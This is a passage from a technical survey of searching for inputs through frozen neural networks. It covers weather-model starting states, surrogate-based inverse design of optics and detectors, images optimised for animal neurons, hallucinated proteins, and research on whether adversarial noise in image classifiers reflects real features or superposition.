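The searches started from ERA5 rather than random pixels, so the search must have added much of the noise. The optimiser may be partly responsible. Vonich and Hakim used Adam, whose first step changes every value by nearly the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient. Even a smooth gradient can therefore produce a change with sharp edges, and nothing in the loss smooths them.

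With their penalty on small-scale variation, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} + \mu \sum_i a_i \left(\nabla^2 \delta x_i\right)^2$$

Here $\delta x$ is the change to the starting state, $a_i$ is the area weight of each grid cell, and $\nabla^2$ is the discrete Laplacian, the sum of a point's four neighbours minus four times its own value. The value of $\mu$ is 0.0005. For a checkerboard that alternates between 1 and −1, the Laplacian has magnitude 8 everywhere. For a wave 40 grid points long, its magnitude is at most about 0.025. At equal power, the penalty for the checkerboard is therefore about 100,000 times as large.

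However, other weather models are clearer examples of denoisers than GraphCast. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, which Vonich and Hakim cite for the effect, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) added random noise as large as each variable's natural variation to the inputs of several models. Aurora and SFNO turned the noisy input into realistic weather. Pangu-Weather reduced the noise but drifted to unrealistic states, and the noise severely disrupted GraphCast's forecasts. GraphCast also tended to amplify fine detail over simulations of many months.

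The size of the noise probably explains the difference. In the study with 732 starting times, Vonich and Hakim also added much weaker noise to the pressure-height field, about a quarter the size of the error in operational estimates. GraphCast's forecasts first moved closer together, and their differences grew only from about the third day, doubling roughly once a day. So GraphCast seems to damp weak noise of the kind a search might leave, but not noise as strong as the weather itself.

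Winkler and Denhard give two reasons why Pangu-Weather damps noise. Its middle layers have far fewer values than the atmospheric fields, so it has to compress the fields. Its 24-hour version also learns to connect states a day apart, and mainly large patterns last that long. Fine noise in a recovered weather state may therefore have little effect on the forecast, whereas the noise in an adversarial image changes the output greatly. Removing the noise and running the forecast again would show whether the forecast depends on it.

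Small-scale noise is also not the main reason GraphCast's recovered states worked poorly in Pangu-Weather. With the penalty in place, one set of searches reduced GraphCast's error by 75% but Pangu-Weather's by only 13%.

### A second model as referee

In the November study, Vonich and Hakim then tested how much of the improvement came from a better starting state and how much from compensating for GraphCast's own errors. They kept the starting state fixed and adjusted GraphCast's weights instead, separately for each of 36 starting dates in 2017. They used low-rank adaptation, which adds a small trainable correction to each chosen weight matrix. Over ten days, changing only the starting state reduced the loss by 79%, changing only the weights reduced it by 76%, and changing both reduced it by 80%. An excellent fit from a changed starting state is therefore no evidence that the original state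 was wrong, because GraphCast with adjusted weights fits almost as well from the original state.

To separate the two, they added Pangu-Weather to the search. At each iteration, they used GraphCast's gradients to propose changes to the starting state and the weights. They then ran a ten-day Pangu-Weather forecast from the proposed state and summed its daily errors in the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard measure of large-scale weather.

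- If both models' forecasts improved, they accepted the change to the starting state.
- If only GraphCast's forecast improved, they rejected that change and adjusted GraphCast's weights instead.
- If GraphCast's forecast did not improve, they changed nothing.

In the first stage, which fitted five days, 17% of the proposals changed the starting state and 45% changed the weights. In the second stage, which fitted ten days, these shares fell to 10% and 22%. The table gives the average reduction in error over ten days when each model ran from the recovered state, with GraphCast using its original weights.

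| How the search chose the starting state | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast alone | 79% | 14% |
| Both models had to improve | 31% | 21% |

When a second model could reject changes to the starting state, less than half of GraphCast's improvement remained, while Pangu-Weather's improvement grew. With the weight correction added back, GraphCast's error reduction returned to 75%. Vonich and Hakim take this to mean that the procedure moved GraphCast's own errors out of the starting state and into the weights, which makes the remaining changes more plausible as corrections to the atmospheric state.

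The weight correction does not seem to improve GraphCast in general, though. On its own, it improved the first day's forecast by 7% but made the fifth day's 9% worse. It worked only with the starting state developed alongside it, which could mean that it had overfitted to that one stretch of weather. In a further experiment, separate weight corrections for each forecast day reduced the loss by 87%. This result led Vonich and Hakim to question their earlier interpretation of the GraphCast results, which was that the atmosphere itself may be predictable for 30 days or more.

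The models agree more closely partly because the search used Pangu-Weather to decide which changes to accept. The table scores Pangu-Weather on the same dates and the same quantity, so its 21% is not an independent test. Both models were also trained on ERA5, and the veto would miss an error they share. A third model that took no part in the search would give a fairer score, and Vonich and Hakim call for both that and a comparison with independent observations. Balloon or satellite observations that ERA5 did not use could show whether the recovered atmosphere is closer to the real one, which agreement between the two forecasts cannot.

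## Checking recovered designs by simulation or experiment

Vonich and Hakim were looking for one particular atmosphere, the one that existed when the forecast began. A designer can accept any lens that focuses the light, so it matters less that many inputs can reach the same target. The recovered design must still do what the network predicted, which the designer can check by running the full simulator or building the design.

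### Inverse design through a surrogate

Inverse design works backwards from a desired behaviour to a shape or material that produces it. Simulators are often slow, so engineers train a surrogate on their results and search through the surrogate instead. They freeze the surrogate $\hat f$, choose a target response $y^*$, and adjust the design $x$ until $\hat f(x)$ is close to $y^*$. They then run the true simulator $f$ on the finished design. The amount by which it misses the target is the re-simulation error, which has two parts:

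$$f(x) - y^* = \left[\hat f(x) - y^*\right] + \left[f(x) - \hat f(x)\right]$$

The search can reduce only the first part. If that part reaches zero, the re-simulation error equals the surrogate's error at the chosen design.

A surrogate with a low average error on test designs can still overestimate the performance of the design that the search selects, because the search favours high predictions and some predictions are high only because of error. Suppose that 1,000 gratings all send 90% of the light in the right direction, and that the surrogate's errors are independent with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The highest predicted efficiency will then be 93.2% on average.

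*Deep learning enables large-scale inverse design of free-form metasurfaces* (2026) reports a gap of about this size for metagratings, finely patterned surfaces that deflect light to a chosen angle. The network overestimated the efficiency of the optimised gratings by a few percent, probably because the search exploited the network's errors. The full solver still gave efficiencies of around 95% for deflection angles up to at least 75 degrees, on par with slower searches through the solver. The researchers generated eight candidates for each angle and built the one that performed best in the solver. Measured efficiencies were about 5% below the solver's, probably because of manufacturing imperfections.

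### The neural adjoint and its false solutions

Ren, Padilla and Malof (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Inverse Models over time, and the Neural-Adjoint method*, named this kind of search the neural adjoint because the network's gradient replaces the one a physical adjoint would compute. They start from many random designs, run gradient descent through the frozen surrogate to get 1,000 solutions for each target, rank these by the surrogate's predictions, and simulate only the top few. On four test problems, the neural adjoint had the lowest average re-simulation error of six methods when each could submit one design.

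The check was weaker for one of the four problems, which was to choose the heights and radii of four small cylinders so that a surface made of them reflects a given spectrum. Checking all the proposed designs in the electromagnetic solver would have taken 400 days, so Ren and colleagues trained a group of neural networks to approximate the solver. The result therefore shows only that the designs reflect the right spectrum according to these networks, which were trained on simulations of the same system and could share the errors of the network used to find the designs.

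Ren and colleagues found that the search often settled on designs outside the range of the training data. In their *Supplementary material* (2020), they illustrate this with a network trained to reproduce $y = \sin x$ for $x$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. They then use gradient descent to find an $x$ for which the network outputs 0.6. In one training run, the network happened to output values near zero outside the training range. One search got stuck there, but its loss stayed high, so the result was easy to discard.

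They trained the network again, and this time its output continued as a sloping straight line on either side of the range. Such a line can cross the target value, and the search accepted the crossings as solutions. If the target is 0.6 and a line reaches it at $x = 4$, the network's output matches the target exactly, although $\sin 4$ is $-0.76$. The re-simulation error was 0.7. Both networks fitted the sine well inside the range, so their accuracy there could not show which one would produce false solutions.

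Their remedy is a boundary penalty, added to the loss during the search:

$$L_{\text{bnd}} = \max\left(0,\; |x - \mu| - \tfrac12 R\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the training inputs and $R$ is their range. In the sine example, the penalty is zero between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ and grows steadily outside. At a false solution, the target loss is at a minimum, so its gradient is zero and only the penalty moves the input back towards the range. With the penalty, the out-of-range solutions disappeared and the re-simulation error fell to 0.004, the network's ordinary approximation error.

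The benefit depends on the problem. In a task where a ball must be thrown to land at a given point, the penalty reduced the error of the best of 200 candidates per target from 4.78 to 0.0000035. In a robotic arm task, the error was already about 0.0000015 without the penalty and fell by less than half with it.

Ren and colleagues point out that the penalty assumes the training data fill a box and the surrogate is equally accurate everywhere inside it. For images and other large grids, nearly all of the box contains no training data. A map of random speckle can have every value within its normal range and still be unlike any training example.

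### Failures inside the allowed range

*Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design* (Xue, Ooi and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that failed even though it could not leave the range of allowed inputs. The designs were frequency-selective surfaces, which let some radio frequencies through and block others. Each repeating unit is an 18 by 18 grid of pixels, each either metal or empty. The pattern is symmetric, so 45 pixels determine the rest, giving about 35 trillion possible designs. A surrogate trained on 8,000 random designs had an average error of 0.02 to 0.03 on new ones, on a scale where 1 is full transmission.

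Xue and colleagues searched for two kinds of surface, one that blocks a band of frequencies (band-stop) and one that transmits only a band (band-pass). They used particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of candidates moves towards the best designs found so far, without gradients. According to the surrogate, most of the 100 runs for each target ended within 0.05 of it. They counted a run as successful if the solver put its best design within 0.1:

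| What guided the search | Band-stop successes | Band-pass successes |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, with every candidate also drawn to the swarm's best design | 10% | 0% |
| Surrogate, with each candidate drawn only to its own best design | 28% | 99% |
| Full solver, with each candidate drawn only to its own best design | 79% | 100% |

Runs for the two targets failed for different reasons. Good band-pass designs are common, and searches with the same surrogate found them in 99 runs out of 100 once a single overrated design could no longer attract the whole swarm. The 0% in the first row was therefore largely due to the search method. Band-stop designs are rarer, both in the training data and among all possible designs. Replacing the surrogate with the solver raised the success rate for this target from 28% to 79%, so the surrogate itself had limited the search. Because this search used no gradients,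 noisy gradients can't be the only reason optimisers exploit surrogates.

Predictions can also be checked against physics without running the solver. The electromagnetic field has to be continuous across the surface, so the reflection $R$ and transmission $T$ must satisfy $1 + \mathrm{Re}(R) = \mathrm{Re}(T)$ and $\mathrm{Im}(R) = \mathrm{Im}(T)$. The more a prediction violated these equations, the larger its error tended to be, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.75. Disagreement among ten separately trained networks predicted the error about as well. Xue and colleagues raised the success rate from less than 10% to over 50% by using the violations to guide a search that also ran the solver on one design per round.

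Yang, Azizzadenesheli and Ren (2025), in *Deep Physics Prior for First Order Inverse Optimization*, found a similar failure with gradient descent. Their surrogate was a Fourier neural operator (FNO), the type that came last in the convection comparison. It predicts the pressure of a fluid seeping through a porous material from a map of the material's permeability. The search looked for a map that would produce a given pressure field, in up to 100 steps:

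| Search | Relative pressure error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Descent from a random map | 0.876 | 757 |
| Descent from a generator's first guess | 0.134 | 9.416 |
| Descent on the input of a generator of plausible maps | 0.023 | 0.236 |

Random sampling through an FNO surrogate reached a relative error of 0.038, but took about 20 times as long as the generator search. The surrogate was therefore good enough to solve the problem, and plain descent failed because it moved to maps where the surrogate was wrong. When the permeability in the data was always either 4 or 12, descent from a random map had an error of only 0.052.

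Yang and colleagues also derive a limit on how badly the generator search can do. Its result is worse than the best possible design by at most

$$L_F\,\epsilon_G + 2\epsilon_F$$

where $\epsilon_G$ measures how closely the generator can reproduce the best design, $L_F$ is the steepest rate at which the surrogate's output can change, and $\epsilon_F$ is the surrogate's largest error on anything the generator can produce. This last error counts twice because the surrogate may underrate the best design and overrate the chosen one. A generator thus helps by shrinking the set of designs on which the surrogate has to be accurate.

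### Retraining where surrogate and simulator disagree

A more direct fix is to add the misjudged designs and their simulated results to the training data, then search again. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues, 2025) repeats these steps in a loop. Gravitational wave detectors use lasers and mirrors to measure tiny distortions of space, and a better design can detect a smaller distortion. The surrogate was first trained on a million random designs. More than 95% of these were infeasible, mostly because the light would have been too strong for some component.

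1. Run 200,000 searches through the frozen surrogate and save five designs from each, from early to late in the search.
2. Calculate the true properties of these million designs with Finesse, the standard simulator for such detectors.
3. Add them to the training data, retrain the surrogate and start again.

Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues did this five times, and the simulated quality of the finished designs improved after every round. For the largest detector, with 169 adjustable parameters, the smallest detectable distortion was $7.9 \times 10^{-24}$. A five-day search using only the simulator reached $1.7 \times 10^{-21}$, about 200 times worse. The simulator, Finesse, provides no gradients, so each step of that search needed 169 extra simulations. An adjoint method would have made the results much closer. For the smallest detector, with 29 parameters, the simulator-only search found the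 better design.

Even the first surrogate, trained only on random designs, produced feasible detectors far better than any in its training data. Leaving the training range is therefore not always harmful, but confirming that it had worked in this case required the simulator.

Dove and Waller (2026), in *Inductively Scalable, Single-Step Neural Surrogates for Wave-Scattering Inverse Problems*, search for disagreements directly. Their surrogate predicts how light spreads through a two-dimensional material, given a map $n$ of the refractive index, which measures how strongly the material slows light, and a map $s$ of the light sources. During training, a second process holds the current surrogate $S$ fixed and changes both maps by gradient ascent to increase its mismatch with the full solver $T$:

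$$\max_{s,\,n}\; \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{\text{pixels}} \left|\frac{S(s,n) - T(s,n)}{r}\right|^2$$

Here $N^2$ is the number of pixels, and $r$ is the typical strength of the solver's field. Dividing by $r$ keeps a few strong resonances from dominating. The solver's answer for each difficult case goes into a store of the latest 100,000 examples, and the surrogate trains on this store. When the surrogate trained only on the newest cases, it usually failed to converge, because the search kept moving to new weaknesses while old ones returned.

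This resembles adversarial training of classifiers, except that the correct output can change with the input. A robust classifier should hardly respond to a small change in a photograph, because the label should stay the same, but a small change to a lens does change the light. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (Sun, 2026) therefore reruns the solver on every altered input and measures only the gap between surrogate and solver. A perfect surrogate would have no gap, however sensitive the physics. For one fluid-flow input, a change of limited size raised the gap from 34.82 to 263.9. Training on such inputs made the surrogates more accurate and less vulnerable to these changes.

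Dove and Waller then ran the design test. They froze the surrogate, adjusted the refractive index for up to 800 steps, and put the finished designs through the full solver. For comparison, they also designed each device with the solver's own gradients:

| Device and measure | Designed through the surrogate | Designed through the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Lens 49 wavelengths wide, intensity at the focus | 1669 | 1839 |
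| Lens 98 wavelengths wide, average intensity at 13 points | 1221 | 1147 |
| Beam splitter, total useful output | 10.55 | 10.24 |
| Beam splitter, division between the two outputs | 51.2% to 48.8% | 49.9% to 50.1% |

The smaller lens designed through the surrogate was 9% dimmer than its counterpart designed through the solver, and the larger was 6% brighter. The two methods also produced similar refractive-index maps, so the surrogate's gradients led to much the same designs as the true gradients. The surrogate was trained only on regions up to 128 pixels wide, while the larger lens occupied a grid 1,024 pixels wide.

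Designing through the surrogate was 1.3 to 26.5 times as fast, not counting training, which used 8.28 million solver results. About 20,000 beam-splitter searches would take that many steps, although half the results were for smaller regions. The surrogate therefore saves time only if people use it for a great many designs.

It is less certain how much of the success is due to training on disagreements. An otherwise identical network trained on random examples made large errors on a set of difficult test cases where the network trained on disagreements was accurate. That comparison only covers predictions. Repeating the lens search through the network trained on random examples would show directly how much the designs improved.

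### Training on reference gradients

Retraining on more designs corrects the gradient only indirectly, by fixing the output at more points. Behroozi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-Constrained Neural Operators for Data-Efficient Forward and Inverse Modeling*, put the gradient itself into the training loss:

$$\mathcal L = \|\hat f(x) - f(x)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\hat J - J\|^2$$

$\hat J$ is the surrogate's Jacobian, and $J$ is the simulation's, computed with an adjoint method or by differentiating the simulation code. A full Jacobian would be very large, so each training step compares only a few randomly chosen rows, which are the input gradients of a few outputs. The weight $\lambda$ adjusts automatically during training.

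The faulty wind surrogate described earlier shows why the second term helps. Its forecasts were wrong by only 2.5%, so training on forecasts alone hardly penalises it. But its gradient was off by 1, 2 and 1 at the three cells it used. The squared mismatch is $1 + 4 + 1 = 6$, six times the squared size of the true gradient, so the second term penalises it heavily.

Behroozi and colleagues trained surrogates with and without the gradient term. They then froze them and searched for the initial state that had led to a given simulated outcome. Because they had made the outcome themselves, they could compare the recovered state with the true one, a stricter check than re-simulation. The table gives relative errors for FNO surrogates of two systems, a substance that drifts and spreads in a flow, and a turbulent fluid:

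| System and training runs | Prediction error, ordinary | Prediction error, with gradients | Recovery error, ordinary | Recovery error, with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting substance, 1,000 | 0.051 | 0.026 | 0.13 | 0.013 |
| Drifting substance, 200 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.018 |
| Turbulent fluid, 1,000 | 0.069 | 0.029 | 0.47 | 0.061 |
| Turbulent fluid, 200 | 0.57 | 0.066 | 0.96 | 0.080 |

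With 1,000 training runs of the drifting substance, the gradient term halved the prediction error and cut the recovery error to a tenth. A surrogate trained with gradients on 200 runs had a larger prediction error than an ordinary one trained on 1,000 (0.12 against 0.051), but its error in recovering the initial state was about a seventh as large (0.018 against 0.13). Chen and colleagues likewise found, for convection, that a surrogate's forecast accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of its gradients. The gradient term improved two other surrogate architectures in the same way.

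Behroozi and colleagues also tried the harder task of working out how the seafloor had moved in a simulated tsunami from the first 30 minutes of readings at a few gauges. Adjusting the seafloor map point by point produced artefacts, so they converted the result into nine numbers that describe an earthquake fault and refined those. The surrogate trained with gradients recovered the position and shape of the movement well. The ordinary one gave a weaker, more blurred result, even with the same nine-number description. They stress that better gradients do not make such a problem well-posed, because many seafloor movements could produce similar readings at a few gauges.

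*Neural Adjoint Method for Meta-optics* (2026) trains a network to output the adjoint gradient directly, at every point of a three-dimensional optical device. Because the network doesn't predict performance, the search can't inflate that prediction, but errors in the predicted gradient can still lead it to poor designs.

Training a surrogate on gradients requires a simulation that can compute them, and anyone with such a simulation could also optimise designs through it directly. The surrogate is worth training only if there are many designs to find or, as with a tsunami, very little time.

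### Images shown to animals

Both repairs need a simulator, and there is none for a mouse's visual cortex. Researchers can instead show the recovered image to the animal. To produce that image, they record how neurons respond to many photographs, train a network to predict the responses, freeze the network, and optimise an image to maximise one neuron's predicted response.

In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) optimised images through a network that predicted the responses of thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice. They then showed the images to the mice, and the same neurons responded significantly more strongly to them than to control images. Many of the images contained complex shapes instead of the simple striped patches that neuroscientists had long considered ideal for this area. Without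 the recordings, someone might have mistaken these unfamiliar shapes for artefacts of the network.

In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) tested optimised images on monkeys, targeting sites in V4, a later stage of visual processing. The images produced about 40% more activity at the target sites than natural images did. The researchers also partly succeeded in activating one site without activating its neighbours.

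These recordings confirm that an image excites a neuron, but not that every part of the image matters. Some of the pattern may have no effect on the neuron, just as leftover starting noise can have no effect on a classifier's output. Showing the animal versions of the image, each with one part removed, would reveal which parts matter. The recordings also can't rule out that another image would excite the neuron more.

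### Proteins made in the laboratory

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and networks can predict the shape from the sequence. Anishchenko, Pellock and colleagues (2021), in *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination*, used such a network to design new proteins. They started with random sequences, for which the predicted shapes were vague, and repeatedly made random changes, keeping mostly those that sharpened the prediction. Like the particle swarm, this search used no gradients.

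Researchers had bacteria make 129 of the resulting proteins, and 27 had a uniform size and optical measurements consistent with the predicted shape. They determined the detailed structures of three, which all closely matched the predictions. Random sequences rarely fold, so a 21% success rate is far higher than one would expect if the network had responded only to meaningless patterns, although it had also given high confidence to the designs that failed.

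In *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022) used AlphaFold2, a more accurate structure predictor, to search for proteins whose copies join into symmetric rings and clusters. Most of the first sequences produced insoluble proteins in bacteria. The researchers kept the predicted shapes and used a second network, ProteinMPNN, to generate new sequences for them. Of 96 redesigned proteins, about three-quarters were soluble and about half appeared to assemble as intended. Crystal structures of seven designs differed from the predictions by a median of 0.6 ångströms, less than the width of an atom.

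The search had therefore found shapes that real proteins can adopt, but its sequences scored better with AlphaFold2 than they worked in a cell. In this case, the researchers could keep the shapes and replace the sequences. Testing only the first sequences would have suggested that AlphaFold2 encodes little about what makes a protein foldable.

Gradient descent through a frozen predictor has since become a practical tool. BindCraft (Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues, 2025, *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft*) backpropagates through AlphaFold2 to design proteins that attach to a chosen target. Between 10% and 100% of the designs tested in the laboratory worked, depending on the target. These rates apply only to designs that had already passed a series of computer checks, and ProteinMPNN had again rewritten part of each sequence.

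## What a noisy result does not show

A network may have learned something meaningful even when the image recovered from it is noisy, just as AlphaFold2 had even though the proteins designed through it were insoluble. This was true of the linear network, which relied on a smooth pattern although the search returned a fine one, and of the CLIP models in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*. In those cases the noise hid what the network had learned, but noise can also be part of what a network has learned.

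### Training a network on the noise

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an adversary has slightly changed every image:

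$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Ordinary training makes no distinction between the two kinds, because both reduce the loss.

They also analyse two classes of normally distributed data with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$. The best classifier takes the sign of the score $x^{T}\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, whose gradient with respect to the input is $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Suppose $\mu$ contains 1 unit of a smooth pattern and 0.05 units of a fine one, and the two vary independently within each class with standard deviations of 1 and 0.05. Classifying by either pattern alone is correct 84% of the time, and using both is correct 92% of the time. But the gradient is $(1, 20)$, so a search from a blank image returns an input that is more than 99% fine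 pattern by squared size. This input looks like noise, even though the fine pattern predicts the class as accurately as the smooth one.

To test whether real photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier and gave every training image a target class. They changed each image slightly, until the classifier assigned it to the target, and replaced its label with the target. For CIFAR-10 the changes had a size of at most 0.5, or about 0.009 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. To a person, the new training set looks like the old one with wrong labels. They then trained a new network on it and tested that network on ordinary photographs with correct labels:

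| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, same target for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strongest evidence because the visible content in that experiment is misleading. For example, if every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that learns from the visible content will classify dogs as cats. If all classes are shifted like this, it will get nearly every test image wrong. The 43.7% must therefore come from the perturbations.

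A companion experiment used representation matching, starting each image from an unrelated photograph. With an ordinary frozen network, the recovered images mostly resembled their starting images, as in Engstrom and colleagues' matching experiment. Ilyas and colleagues gave each recovered image its target's label and trained a new network on these labelled images. The new network classified ordinary test images well but had almost no robustness. Networks with a different architecture also classified ordinary test images well after this training.

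They conclude that a prior that makes recovered inputs look natural in visualisations may hide patterns the network uses, so an explanation of an ordinary network may not be able to be both faithful and readable.

### Leaks, bugs and copied labels

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several replies published in the journal *Distill* in August 2019, Goh (2019) asked whether the perturbations contained faint traces of visible features. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the perturbation can shift it by 0.1. With random targets, the images labelled "cat" are half cats and half dogs, so the feature averages 0 before the perturbation and 0.1 after it. A new network can learn from that difference. If all the labels are swapped instead, the images labelled "cat" are dogs with a value of −0.9, so the feature still indicates a dog, contrary to the label.

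Goh measured this leak with ten features from a robust linear classifier. A linear model trained on these features alone reached 23.5% on CIFAR-10 with random targets, but only 6.81%, below chance, with a fixed target for each class. So a good part of the 63.3% with random targets may come from robust features, but this objection doesn't affect the 43.7% with fixed targets.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that work on one network $f$ and on no other. He trained ten more networks $f_i$ in the same way and minimised

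$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i} L(f_i, x, y)$$

where $t$ is the target class and $y$ the true one. The perturbation has to fool $f$ while the other ten still classify the image correctly. He then repeated the fixed-target experiment on CIFAR-10:

| Perturbation | Fools $f$ | Fools a newly trained network | Training on it: accuracy on true labels | Training on it: agreement with shifted labels |
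|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new network learned nothing useful from Nakkiran's perturbations and relied on the visible content instead. Some noise that excites a network is therefore specific to that network, and nobody can tell by looking at a recovered input which kind of noise it contains. When he limited how much each pixel could change instead of the overall size of the change, a new network learned the true labels from even ordinary perturbations less well than it learned the shifted labels from the visible content (23.7% against 40.4%). How much a network learns from the noise depends on how the search limits that noise.

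Nakkiran also built a problem in which the data contain no fragile pattern. The images are all black or all white, with pixel values near −1 or 1 and slight noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier tolerates changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. When a ResNet-18 was trained until it had memorised the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 were enough to alter its answer on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the fragility came from memorising the wrong labels.

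Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They add that Nakkiran's perturbations do not transfer between networks and that networks learn nothing useful from training on them, which strengthens the link between transfer and useful features. Transfer is therefore a better guide than appearance to whether a noisy input reflects something in the data. Noise is not evidence of knowledge by itself, since Salvatore and colleagues also got noise from CLIP when they used a meaningless prompt.

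Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that a new network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two passes, to 63.1% accuracy, and kept only the 18,768 training images it misclassified, labelled with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these reached 49.7% on the ordinary test set. He also used a digit classifier to label pictures of clothing, and a network trained on those pictures and labels recognised 91.04% of handwritten digits. Wallace concluded that Ilyas and colleagues' experiment is a special case of distillation, in which one network is trained on another's answers.

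Ilyas and colleagues reply that distillation across architectures can only pass on features, which is their own hypothesis, and that Nakkiran's perturbations also match the first network's outputs, yet a second network learns nothing from them. The disagreement matters less than it seems for interpreting a recovered input, because if noise can carry information about classes from one network to another, the first network had that information, whatever the process is called.

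### Whether predictive noise counts as meaningful

A network could still have learned predictive patterns that have little to do with the objects. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, compare such patterns to a backdoor, a meaningless mark added to every training image of a class. They built two training sets by representation matching from random starts, a noisy-looking one from an ordinary classifier and a recognisable one from a robust classifier.

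They then trained networks on each set in four ways: with labels, by matching altered copies of an image, by filling in hidden parts of it, and by removing added noise, as diffusion models do. They used a linear classifier to measure how much each network had learned about the classes, as a fraction of what the same method achieved on ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four fractions was 0.791 for the robust classifier's images and 0.307 for the ordinary classifier's. Training with labels worked much better than the other methods on the ordinary classifier's images. Li and colleagues conclude that the noisy patterns are shortcuts specific to training with labels.

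This supports a narrower description of what an ordinary classifier has learned, but not the view that it has learned nothing. The comparison also puts noisy images at a disadvantage, because a method that has to fill in hidden parts of an image will mostly model the speckle, even if the speckle contains a faint pattern that predicts the class.

The philosophical study *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) treats the patterns as useful for prediction but asks whether they belong to the objects or are artefacts. It also discusses an experiment in which people chose between possible labels for adversarial images. For most of the images, they picked the computer's label at rates well above chance, so what looks like noise can be meaningful even to people.

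The training experiments suggest a direct way to test whether noisy recovered inputs contain information about digits. One could recover thousands of random-looking digits like those Pattichis and colleagues got from vision transformers, train a new network on them, and test it on real handwriting. Accuracy well above chance would mean that the noisy images contain information about digits. Failure would be harder to interpret, because noise left over from the starting input might hide any pattern.

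### Many features sharing the same units

More recent accounts explain how noise could arise from features that are individually meaningful. A layer with 400 units can represent far more than 400 features if their directions need not be perpendicular. This is called superposition. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, with every direction of length 1, then reading out feature $j$ from the layer gives

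$$v_j^{T}h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\, v_j^{T}v_i$$

Other features interfere with the measurement of a given feature when their directions overlap with its own. Two random directions in 400 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.05. If a photograph activates 20 other features at full strength, their contributions partly cancel and add up to about 0.2, which a network can learn to ignore.

An optimiser can raise a feature's readout by adding up small contributions from many unrelated features. Suppose that 10,000 other features each overlap with an "ostrich" feature by 0.05, and that activating any of the features, including the ostrich one, takes an equally large change in the image. A search that starts from a blank image and raises the ostrich readout to 1 sets the ostrich feature itself to about 0.04 and every other feature to about 0.002, so the unrelated features supply 96% of the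 response. An image made of faint traces of 10,000 features would probably look like noise, even though the network has a good ostrich feature.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units. The rarer each feature was in the data, the more features the network packed into the 20 units, and the more vulnerable it generally became. Adversarial training reduced the number of features packed in, and the average interference between features was about twice as high in ordinary networks as in robust ones. On this account, Ilyas and colleagues' new networks could learn from perturbations because the perturbations combined traces of many useful features.

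Gorton and Lewis also examined ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list. With the same number of entries, the autoencoders reconstructed robust networks' activations more accurately than those of non-robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of the network, an ordinary image activated 126 entries on average and an image perturbed over many steps activated 351. The increase fits the theory, but any unusual activation pattern might need more entries. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot change the amount of superposition in a real network, so they can't say how much of its vulnerability superposition causes.

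Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make a more exact prediction. In their artificial task, each input contains separate evidence for $k$ classes, and a linear network passes it through fewer than $k$ units. If $W_e$ maps the input to those units and $w_j$ is the direction that the network reads for class $j$, the most efficient perturbation from class $j$ to class $k$ is

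$$\delta \propto W_e^{T}(w_k - w_j)$$

The perturbation changes the evidence for every class whose direction overlaps with $w_k - w_j$, including classes that are neither the original nor the target. Perturbations found by gradient descent had a cosine similarity with the one given by this formula of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 units and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 units.

Close agreement is unsurprising in a linear network, where the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores. The transfer results are more informative, because the share of perturbations that transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% as their arrangements of class directions became more alike. Stevinson and colleagues also report the predicted structure in vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not the only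 possible cause.

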